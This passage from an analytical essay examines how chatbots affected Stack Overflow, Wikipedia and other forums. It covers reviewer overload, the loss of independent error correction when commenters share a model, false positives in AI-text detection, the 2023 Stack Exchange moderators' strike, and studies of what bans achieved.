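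The departures have other possible explanations. People who enjoy answering questions may leave a site that has lost most of its questions, even if nobody has ever pasted a chatbot's answer there. Activity records show when people stopped posting but not why. The dating is also imprecise, because InfrastructureNews places the start of the faster departures in 2022, and ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that year. A researcher could separate the explanations by comparing experts in subjects that kept their questions with experts in subjects that lost them, since signal compression should drive people out of both.

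### When checkers have too much to check

Generated answers overwhelmed Stack Overflow's volunteers in December 2022. The site now receives only about thirty questions a day, but volunteers who maintain open-source software face a similar overload because anyone with a chatbot can send them a proposed change.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that volunteers have ten hours a week and need ten minutes to check each contribution, so they can check 60. If 60 arrive and six are wrong, they find all six. If 300 arrive and 30 are wrong, they can check only a fifth, so on average they still find six and miss 24. To do better, they have to guess which contributions are most likely to be wrong before they read them closely.

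*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey of people who review pull requests and describes how they make that guess. The most common reason for putting off a review, named by 64.9 per cent of respondents, was a vague or generic description written by AI. Reviewers also suspected some contributors of submitting a change without intending to stay and deal with its consequences. The usual response, chosen by 55.6 per cent, was to ask these contributors to show that they understood the change before anyone reviewed it.

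Only 23.4 per cent of the respondents gave much weight to a contributor's active GitHub profile, and 21.3 per cent to a stated intention to keep contributing. More than 80 per cent gave weight to evidence of testing and to a professional response to the first round of feedback. According to the survey, the response matters because it is hard to respond well to criticism of a change without understanding the change.

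Replies to code review may stop showing whether a contributor understands the change. A contributor can paste the reviewer's criticism into a chatbot and send back its reply, and a good model may well explain the change better than the contributor could. The reviewer will then get a sensible answer, which helps improve the software, but won't learn whether a person could fix the code a year later.

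Most respondents who discussed unequal effort said they explained and mentored in proportion to the effort they saw. Each reviewer is being reasonable, but the habit leads to fewer written corrections. When reviewers ignore a careless change, the contributor doesn't learn what was wrong with it, and neither does anyone who later makes the same mistake. The same thing happens on a forum when an expert recognises a pasted chatbot answer and downvotes it without comment. Readers see the downvote but can't tell whether the expert objected to a false step or to the use of a chatbot.

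The respondents thought it fair to treat a change more strictly because it lacked evidence or effort, but not merely because an AI had written it. Milo's checked and labelled post about the counter would probably have met their standard, since he explained what he had run and fixed.

### When commenters use the same model

Readers may also fail to correct an error because they asked the same chatbot. Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Ronaldo's a poser!*, studied arguments in which everyone had the same source. They put 39 people who followed football into 13 groups of three, and each group argued on a small forum about whether Lionel Messi or Cristiano Ronaldo was the better player. Two opponents took turns for about 45 minutes, and then a third person joined for a free debate of about the same length. Participants could use ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as often as they liked, but no search engine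 or other source.

The posts began to resemble one another. In one group, the final of the 2016 European Championship came up six times because ChatGPT kept mentioning it. The posts were also similar partly because of how people wrote their prompts. A Messi supporter pasted in a post by his opponent, who had also used ChatGPT, and asked for an argument against it. The reply had the same structure as the opponent's post, with Messi's trophies in place of Ronaldo's, and he based his own post on it. Something similar happened between two people on the same side.

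Participants also picked the parts of ChatGPT's replies that suited them. One asked about Ronaldo's and Messi's records in the Spanish league and the Champions League, but posted only the Champions League figures, in which Ronaldo had 140 goals in 183 matches and Messi 129 in 163, and concluded that Ronaldo was better. By the same figures, Messi had scored slightly more goals per match.

The experiment had no group that argued without ChatGPT, so it can't show how much of the repetition ChatGPT caused. Football fans have argued about these two players for years and would repeat themselves anyway. The ban on search engines also ensured that participants shared a source, whereas people on a real forum can look things up. Zeng and colleagues examined how similar the posts were but didn't measure how often one person repeated another's mistake. The experiment shows how a shared chatbot can narrow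 an argument, but not how often this hides an error on a programming forum.

It also shows that most of the statistics in the posts came from ChatGPT, while facts and personal observations tended to come from the participants. One participant could describe a training session he had attended in Hong Kong, where Messi stopped early. ChatGPT could hardly have supplied that account, just as it can't report what broke in a database it has never run. Participants also used ChatGPT less after the third person joined, because they wanted to communicate better with one another.

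### Five commenters, one question

A small calculation with invented numbers shows what a thread loses when its commenters share a source. Suppose five people answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 70 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, at least three of them will be right 84 per cent of the time:

- exactly three right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² ≈ 0.309
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 ≈ 0.360
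- all five right: 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168

The majority of the five independent people is right about 83.7 per cent of the time. If all five instead paste the answer of one model that is right 80 per cent of the time, and it gives each of them the same answer, the majority is right only 80 per cent of the time. The group does worse, although every member has a better source. With a model that is right 90 per cent of the time, the group does better than the five independent people.

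A majority isn't what corrects an answer on Stack Overflow, however. One reader who notices the mistake and can demonstrate it is enough. So it also matters how often all five people are wrong together:

| | Five independent people, each right 70% of the time | Five people pasting one model that is right 80% of the time | Five people pasting one model that is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
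| The majority is right | 84% | 80% | 90% |
| Nobody gives the right answer | 0.2% | 20% | 10% |

Each of the five independent people is wrong 30% of the time, so all five are wrong about once in 400 times (0.3⁵ = 0.00243). When their majority is wrong, somebody in the thread nearly always disagrees, and a reader can ask that person why. The better model is wrong once in ten times, and the reader then sees five people in agreement and no reason to look further.

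Agreement is also weaker evidence when it comes from one source. If five people who are each right 70% of the time independently say yes, their agreement is about 69 times as likely if the answer is yes as if it is no, since (0.7 / 0.3)⁵ is about 69. If all five instead copy the answer of the better model, which is right 90% of the time, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.1, or 9, the same as for one copy. A reader who doesn't know that all five used the same chatbot will be much too confident in the answer.

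One person who works the question out alone can restore much of the missing error correction. If four people paste the better model's answer and the fifth thinks independently, the majority still always follows the model. But when the model is wrong, the fifth person will object with the right answer 70 per cent of the time. This person will also object wrongly in 27 per cent of all threads, compared with 7 per cent in which the objection is right. Readers therefore can't tell from a disagreement alone who is right, but if the objector posts a test like Milo's, they can find out in a minute.

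Real people's answers aren't independent either. Programmers read the same textbooks and fall for the same misconceptions, and many have believed that `volatile` makes a counter safe. These shared errors lower the 84 per cent and make it more common for all five to be wrong. Commenters may also get different answers from the same chatbot, or use different chatbots. Both effects make the contrast smaller in practice than in the table, but it probably doesn't vanish.

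### Whether chatbots leave experts the hard questions

On a more hopeful view, chatbots take over the routine questions, so volunteers can spend their time on unsolved problems. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* reports on a working paper by Neha Sharma and Simin Li, who examined about 9.3 million Stack Overflow questions from 2018 to 2023. They counted a question as novel if its tags, the subject labels that users attach, had never appeared together before. After ChatGPT's release, questions with existing tag combinations fell by 13.4 per cent, or about 10,700 a month, while novel ones rose by 3.9 per cent, or about 1,700 a month. Seven months after the release, novel questions made up 40.9 per cent of the total.

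A question with a new combination of tags can still be about an ordinary problem, but Han and colleagues measured difficulty in other ways and found a shift in the same direction. Losing easy questions may not matter much in itself, because many of them repeated questions that somebody had already answered, and moderators had been closing duplicates for years. People who ask a chatbot also get a reply in seconds, and nobody tells them that their question is a duplicate.

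The later figures are less encouraging, because the share of hard questions can rise while their number falls. If the Python shares that Han and colleagues found held across the whole site, the site received about 16,000 advanced questions in November 2022 and about 2,200 in December 2025. Sharma and Li counted an extra 1,700 novel questions a month in 2023, which is more than the total number of questions the site received in September 2026. The hard questions lasted longer than the easy ones, but most of them have now gone too, presumably because improved models can answer more of them.

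Sharma herself doubts that the specialised site can survive on its own. She says routine questions generate the traffic, and models are "thinning the source that created them". Han and colleagues add that beginners have traditionally learned through easy problems. Today's experts on Stack Overflow once asked basic questions and answered slightly less basic ones, and a site with only advanced questions offers newcomers little they can do.

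On 29 October 2026, Stack Overflow's senior vice-president of community responded to headlines about falling numbers by accusing those predicting the site's end of mistaking "a change in how people access knowledge" for the loss of the knowledge (quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow*, 2026). The counts leave out reading, and PPC Land puts the archive at roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers. But an archive keeps its value only while somebody maintains it. The pandas answer concerned a routine task, and its fix depended on a reader who tried the code and came back to comment. A reader who gets the same code from a chatbot can't leave a comment beneath it for others to see.

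Models could help maintain answers. Shanto and colleagues built a tool on GPT-4o that detects whether a comment led to an edit. In a test on Java answers, 81 per cent of the comment-edit pairs it accepted were genuine, and it found 74 per cent of the genuine pairs. They also describe earlier work by Mai and colleagues, who trained a model to rewrite answers in response to comments and submitted some of its edits to the site. A better tool might work through the many update requests that nobody has dealt with. People would still need to write the comments, and someone who knows the subject would need to notice when the tool had followed a mistaken one.

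## Whether bans can be enforced, and what they cost

A site that bans chatbot text has to work out which posts a chatbot wrote. A pasted answer is ordinary text under a person's username, so moderators seldom have proof. They rely on clues and sometimes accuse people who wrote every word themselves.

### The clues moderators use

The best clue that a post came from a chatbot is a telltale phrase left in by mistake. When Wikipedia first allowed administrators to delete generated articles without the usual discussion, 404 Media gave "Here is your Wikipedia article on" and "Up to my last training update" as examples of text that would qualify. Almost nobody types such phrases by hand, so relying on them rarely leads to a false accusation, but a poster can delete them in seconds.

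Invented or irrelevant references are nearly as useful for enforcement. One example under the same rule was a computer science article that cited research on beetles. Readers can look a reference up, and a false one is a reason to remove the text whoever wrote it, so moderators don't have to prove where the text came from.

Moderators also look at how fast someone posts and what they posted before. A person who writes one short answer a month and then posts a dozen long ones in an afternoon has probably had help. In comments preserved in Stack Exchange's *Timeline for GPT on the platform* (2023), a user called Passer By said they relied heavily on a poster's history once a post seemed fishy. Another, NotTheDr01ds, thought that some users could recognise unedited ChatGPT output at a very high rate from the text alone. Neither method is easy to test, because posters who deny using a chatbot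 may be telling the truth.

Writing habits are the least reliable clue. Wikipedia's *Signs of AI writing*, an advice page by volunteers who clean up generated articles, collects hundreds of examples. Its editors explain that a model tends to replace unusual facts with statements that would fit almost anything, so the "inventor of the first train-coupling device" might become "a revolutionary titan of industry". One article called the founding of Catalonia's statistics office "a pivotal moment in the evolution of regional statistics in Spain". Models also often mention that a business has an active social media presence, which Wikipedia's articles seldom did before about 2024. These signs change as new models are released. GPT-4 praised its subjects blatantly, while newer models are often subtler.

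The editors warn against treating the signs as proof. Models learned from human writing, including Wikipedia, so people use the same phrases, especially in blogs and editorials. The editors tell readers not to rely solely on detection programs or too much on their own judgment. They cite a 2025 study in which people who used LLMs heavily recognised generated articles about 90 per cent of the time, while people who rarely used them did little better than chance. They also ask editors to do more than fix the style, because deleting a flowery phrase may leave an invented fact in place and make the generated text harder to spot.

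Under Wikipedia's original fast-track deletion rule, signs based on style "should not, on their own, serve as the sole basis" for concluding that a model wrote a page, according to *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content*. The rule covered generated pages that no person had reviewed. In August 2026 editors changed it to cover "unambiguously LLM-generated pages", as Czarking0, Mitchsavl and Barkeep49 (2026) reported in *Again and Again*, a column in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper. Editors also added technical indicators of what counts as unambiguous. An administrator therefore no longer has to infer that nobody checked the page, but still has to be sure that a model wrote it. Levivich, who summed up the discussion, noted that editors hadn't clearly agreed how to treat computer code.

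### Why a good detector still accuses innocent people

Detection programs look for patterns that people may miss. GPTZero, one of the best known, measures how predictable each word is and how much sentence length varies, because models tend to write predictable words in sentences of similar length. Some people also write this way, particularly in a language they are still learning, so a program may produce a false positive by labeling their writing as generated.

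In *SOGPTSpotter*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a detector for Stack Overflow answers that also uses the question. It has GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2024, answer the same question, then measures how similar the posted answer is to the model's. If the similarity passes a fixed threshold, the detector labels the posted answer as AI-generated.

The researchers tested it on 600 questions kept out of its training data, each with one human answer and one generated answer. It classified 97.67 per cent of the answers correctly. Its published scores imply that it caught 580 of the 600 generated answers and wrongly flagged 8 of the 600 human ones. By the same calculation, GPTZero caught 450 and wrongly flagged 87.

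The test favoured the detector in some ways. GPT-4 Turbo wrote both the generated answers and the ones the program compared them with, whereas someone on Stack Overflow could paste from any model. The human answers had all been accepted and had more than five upvotes, and their writers had over 1,000 reputation points. The sample therefore probably included few newcomers or people with shaky English, who have the most to fear from a false accusation. On the other hand, the researchers made the generated answers harder to catch by adding filler words such as "you know" and cutting typical chatbot phrases. The program still had trouble with short answers that read like a person's.

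Ma and colleagues then ran the detector on recent Stack Overflow answers, and moderators removed 47 of the posts it flagged. The moderators evidently found the flags convincing, but they didn't know who had written the posts.

Half the answers in the main test were generated, and on a real site the share is usually much lower. This matters more than it seems. Take an imaginary detector that catches 95 per cent of generated answers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of human ones, and run it on 10,000 answers. All the numbers in this table are invented:

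| Share of answers that are generated | Generated answers flagged | Human answers flagged | Share of flagged answers that a person wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 100 | 2% |
| 10% | 950 | 180 | 16% |
| 2% | 190 | 196 | 51% |

In the last row, only 200 answers are generated and 9,800 are human. The detector's error rates are the same as before, but because there are so many more human answers, they make up more than half of those it flags.

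The share of an expert's tags that are wrong depends on how many of the pages they check are AI-generated. Wikipedia's advice page overlooks this when it says that an expert who tags ten pages as generated has probably made one mistake. That is correct if about half the pages the expert checks are generated. If only 50 out of 1,000 are, an expert who is right 90 per cent of the time will correctly tag 45 pages and wrongly tag 95. Editors mostly check pages that already look suspicious, so they probably do better than this.

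Low shares of generated text are also hard to measure. *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (Gilbert, 2026) cites estimates that about 5 per cent of the content on Reddit and Wikipedia is generated, compared with as much as 40 per cent on LinkedIn. But a detector that wrongly flags 2 per cent of human writing would flag 2 per cent of the text on a site with no generated content. An estimate of 5 per cent therefore needs to be corrected for false positives, which could lower it substantially.

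### The 2023 moderators' strike

The largest dispute so far over enforcing a ban centred on false positives. Stack Overflow is part of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites moderated by elected volunteers. Under the ban, Stack Overflow's moderators could suspend people for 30 days for a first offence. On 29 May 2023 the company that runs the network privately ordered its moderators to stop suspending people for generated text.

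In the full order, released that July, Stack Exchange (2023) told moderators to ignore detection programs and their own intuition. They could accept only the poster's admission as evidence, and they were not to trick or press anyone into making one. A leftover chatbot phrase counted as an admission. Moderators could still suspend someone who posted a flood of poor answers, as long as they gave quality as the reason.

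The company's staff had run detection programs on posts from before ChatGPT's release, and the programs wrongly labelled 32 per cent of them as generated. Requiring more than one program to agree reduced the figure to about 12 per cent, which was still far too high. Staff also feared that the programs discriminated against people who had learned English as a second language. Users in Pakistan received 3.6 times as many suspensions for generated text as their share of the site's activity would predict, and users in the United States 0.6 times as many. A commenter pointed out that people in some countries might use ChatGPT more, and the company did not know how use differed between countries.

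A week or so later, Philippe, the company's vice-president for community, made a further argument in *GPT on the platform*. He looked at people who posted at least three answers in a week. Before the ban, about 0.4 per cent of them were suspended within three weeks, and afterwards about 6.6 per cent were. He calculated that if all the extra suspensions were deserved, Stack Overflow must have been receiving at least 330 generated answers a week. The company estimated between 70 and 100, so he concluded that many of the suspended people had probably not used ChatGPT.

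That estimate came from the drafts that Stack Overflow saves a few seconds after a user stops typing. People who paste a finished answer leave fewer drafts than people who write one on the site. Many people paste answers they wrote themselves elsewhere, so the method can't identify individual generated answers, but it can estimate how many there are when an unusual number of answers have few drafts. By this measure, Stack Overflow received about 700 generated answers a week in early 2023, or 2.5 per cent of the total, and the number then fell steeply.

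Someone who pastes a chatbot's answer and then edits it in the answer box leaves drafts, just as someone writing their own answer does. If posters had begun to do this, perhaps to avoid suspension, the estimate would have fallen even if the number of generated answers had not. Philippe admitted that a change in behaviour could hide generated answers, but thought it unlikely. He also admitted that the company couldn't list the moderators' mistakes, because it was no better than they were at telling whether a chatbot had written a post.

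Philippe suggested that wrongful suspensions were driving away regular contributors, whose number had fallen by 42 per cent since ChatGPT's release. He ruled out a shortage of questions because questions per frequent answerer had risen. But that ratio rises whenever answerers leave faster than questions decline, whatever their reason for leaving.

The company's figures were good evidence against detection programs. One popular program, from Hugging Face, wrongly flagged about 18% of 500 older answers at its normal setting. Philippe wanted a rate below 2%, and even at that rate he expected about 150 wrongful suspensions on Stack Overflow in six months. But the moderators didn't depend only on programs, and nobody had measured how often moderators were wrong when they read a post alongside its author's other posts.

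The order also came as a surprise. A day later, Stack Exchange announced a public version, which set what it called a very strict standard of evidence. The company acknowledged that this standard would rule out most of the suspensions so far. Moderators knew that their private instructions went further, but they weren't allowed to say so. They thought the ban now existed in name only.

On 5 June 2023 moderators and other users went on strike. They wanted the company to publish the private instructions, consult its volunteers before changing the rules, and withdraw the order so that each site could enforce its own ban. Wu, Ajmani and colleagues (*AI Didn't Start the Fire*, 2025) read 2,070 messages from the network's policy forum and interviewed 14 current and former users, moderators and employees. They describe how spam and unreviewed posts quickly piled up, especially on Stack Overflow.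 Volunteers had also switched off SmokeDetector, the program they had built to catch spam across the network.

Wu and colleagues found that many strikers had distrusted the company since 2019, when it removed a well-known moderator called Monica without warning. One former moderator told the researchers that the same problem would probably not have caused a strike in 2015. In early June the company also stopped publishing its regular free copies of the sites' content, which angered people who had contributed on the understanding that the content would stay free. The researchers recruited partly through a chat server that moderators had used during the strike, so they may have heard more from the strike's supporters than from its critics.

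Three negotiators from each side reached an agreement on 2 August. Under the interim policy that Stack Exchange published, moderators could again act against a post that showed one strong sign or several weak signs of being generated, but had to explain which signs they had used if staff asked. The company offered to publish the list of signs, but the moderators wanted it kept secret so that posters couldn't use it to avoid detection. Philippe apologised to moderators who had felt accused of racism.

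The company also promised to keep the sites' data freely available and to give moderators at least seven working days to comment on new network-wide rules. It agreed to show a warning to people who paste text into the answer box, because many of the people moderators had suspended hadn't known about the ban. After several votes, the organisers ended the strike on 7 August.

The invented detector illustrates why the rule about several weak signs makes sense. In the last row of the table, it flagged 190 generated answers and 196 human ones. Suppose moderators also look for a second sign, which appears in 80 per cent of generated answers and 5 per cent of human ones. If the two signs are unrelated, 152 generated answers and about 10 human ones show both, so only 6 per cent of the accused are innocent. The gain is smaller if the signs tend to occur together, since a person's stiff, formal English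 may well produce both.

### What the bans achieved

Nobody can see what a site with a ban would have looked like without it, so *Unraveling the Impact*, a study in *Information Systems Research*, compares Stack Overflow with AskProgramming, a section of Reddit where people ask similar questions. The study measures how posts on each site changed after Stack Overflow announced its ban, then subtracts one change from the other to remove the effect of anything that influenced both sites equally.

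Compared with answers on AskProgramming, those on Stack Overflow became longer, more positive in tone and more complex in language, and they received more upvotes. The questions showed no such change. The researchers argue that when a site forbids generated text, people who answer make more effort to show that they know the subject. Participants did this in an experiment that asked 440 people to imagine such a situation. A separate check using Italy's temporary national ban on ChatGPT supported the results.

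Stack Overflow also received fewer questions and answers and had fewer first-time contributors, apparently because of the ban. The site lost little if the missing newcomers were mostly people with a chatbot and no knowledge of the subject, but it lost some future experts if they were beginners who feared being accused of using one.

It is hard to attribute all of these changes to the ban, because it came five days after ChatGPT's release. If ChatGPT drew people away from Stack Overflow more than from Reddit, as Burtch, Lee and Chen found, the number of posts would have fallen even without a ban. The votes are ambiguous too, because deleting poor answers can raise the average score of the rest even if nobody writes a better one. Answers might also have become longer and more positive because some posters were using ChatGPT undetected. The experiment makes the researchers' explanation more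 plausible, but people who imagine a ban may not behave as they would on a real site.

Liu (2026), in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, looked for traces of generated text in 3.8 million answers on 170 Stack Exchange sites from January 2019 to March 2024. Liu excluded Stack Overflow because it would have swamped the rest. Liu counted answers containing any of 56 words that models overuse, such as "crucial", "ensure" and "furthermore", and compared the results with those for 1,000 lists of ordinary words that had been about as common.

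From spring 2023, the model-typical words were about 14 per cent more common than their earlier trend predicted. The largest rise among the comparison lists was about 7 per cent. The word "delve", often treated as a giveaway, didn't become more common.

The words rose about 29 per cent compared with ordinary words on the third of sites where users had edited the fewest answers before ChatGPT, but didn't rise on the most edited third. The difference depended on how often authors revised their own answers, so corrections by other people don't seem to explain it. The same pattern appeared among answers that nobody had edited, so editors can't have produced it by removing the words. Perhaps people who habitually revise their work have less use for a chatbot. Liu hadn't planned to study editing and found the pattern by comparing 15 features of the sites, so the result needs confirmation elsewhere.

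Liu's data can't show whether the bans worked. Many of these sites announced rules against generated text, but Liu had no record of which ones or when, so Liu couldn't compare sites with and without bans. Words like "crucial" also can't identify a generated answer, because someone who reads chatbot replies all day may start using them unaided.

Another difficulty is that the public archive leaves out deleted answers, so a site whose moderators removed every generated answer would look the same as one where nobody had posted any. Liu compared copies of the archive from September 2023 and April 2024 and found that 4,663 answers had disappeared, too few out of 3.55 million to change the results. On sites with a lot of code, answers posted after ChatGPT's release and later deleted contained nearly twice as many words typical of language models as those that stayed, so moderators there may have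 been correctly identifying generated answers.

But the comparison misses anything deleted before September 2023, a period that includes the first months of the bans, when moderators were probably busiest. Liu looked for gaps in the numbering of posts from that period and found no sign of more deletions on the heavily edited sites. This is weak evidence, since people delete posts for many reasons.

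### The work of deciding who is human

Gilbert, a researcher who also moderates Reddit's history forum AskHistorians, describes what enforcement is like for volunteers. The forum promises thorough answers from people who know the subject, and its moderators have always removed jokes, links and short replies. They do this partly because Reddit's voting favours the earliest replies, and a good answer takes time to write. A generated answer can be long and still be posted first. Moderators now have to judge whether a writer is a person, as well as whether the writer knows the history.

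Members have also started accusing one another. According to Gilbert, the accused are rarely bots and often real experts, once including a famous historian who had taken part for years. She writes that accusations fall more often on people learning English, people from former Commonwealth countries and disabled people, which matches what Stack Exchange's staff feared. AskHistorians removes all public accusations. Its moderators allow some use of AI and hear appeals, but they still sometimes mistake a real person for a bot and ban them, and Gilbert has seen people withdraw from the forum after a mistaken accusation. She doesn't say how many such mistakes occur, and moderators can only know about those that somebody appeals.

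Smaller forums have similar problems. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a discussion among users of the forum software Discourse, one manager said that moderating generated posts took too much of a small team's time and led to arguments with people who resented being moderated. The manager set up a program based on GPT-5.5 that scans new members' posts, flags those that look generated and sends a polite explanation. Moderators can overrule it. The manager called it very accurate and said it had avoided conflict. But on a forum with few generated posts, even an accurate program can flag many innocent newcomers, and some may leave without complaining.

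### Whether bans reward people who hide

Another manager in the same discussion had found AI writing increasingly hard to detect because people use tools such as Humanizer, which remove its typical signs. Detection programs had not helped, since they too often accused the wrong people. Public lists of signs can also help people disguise AI writing. Fast Company's *How to disguise your AI writing* (2025) recommends pasting Wikipedia's entire list into a chatbot's prompt, which its writer found gave noticeably better prose. The moderators at Stack Exchange kept their own list secret to prevent this, but the secrecy also makes it harder for accused people to defend themselves.

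A ban can therefore penalize the wrong people most. On Stack Overflow, a poster who credits ChatGPT has the answer deleted, while one who hides its use keeps both the answer and the reputation points. Moderators may also suspect people who write formal English without using a chatbot, as Thryduulf warned on Wikipedia.

The objection that posters can disguise chatbot answers has limits, because disguise takes some effort and the people who flooded Stack Overflow in 2022 were mostly avoiding effort. Many posters also broke the ban only because they didn't know about it, and a warning beside the answer box can stop them without accusing anyone.

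Editing a chatbot's prose doesn't correct its mistakes. A poster can remove telltale words like "pivotal" and still leave a reference that doesn't exist, or a false claim that a volatile counter is thread-safe. On Wikipedia an editor can remove the paragraph because its source doesn't support it, and on Stack Overflow a reader can run the code and vote the answer down. Members of a site that wants only human conversation have no such test, so if the editing is good enough, they will go on talking to a chatbot without knowing it.
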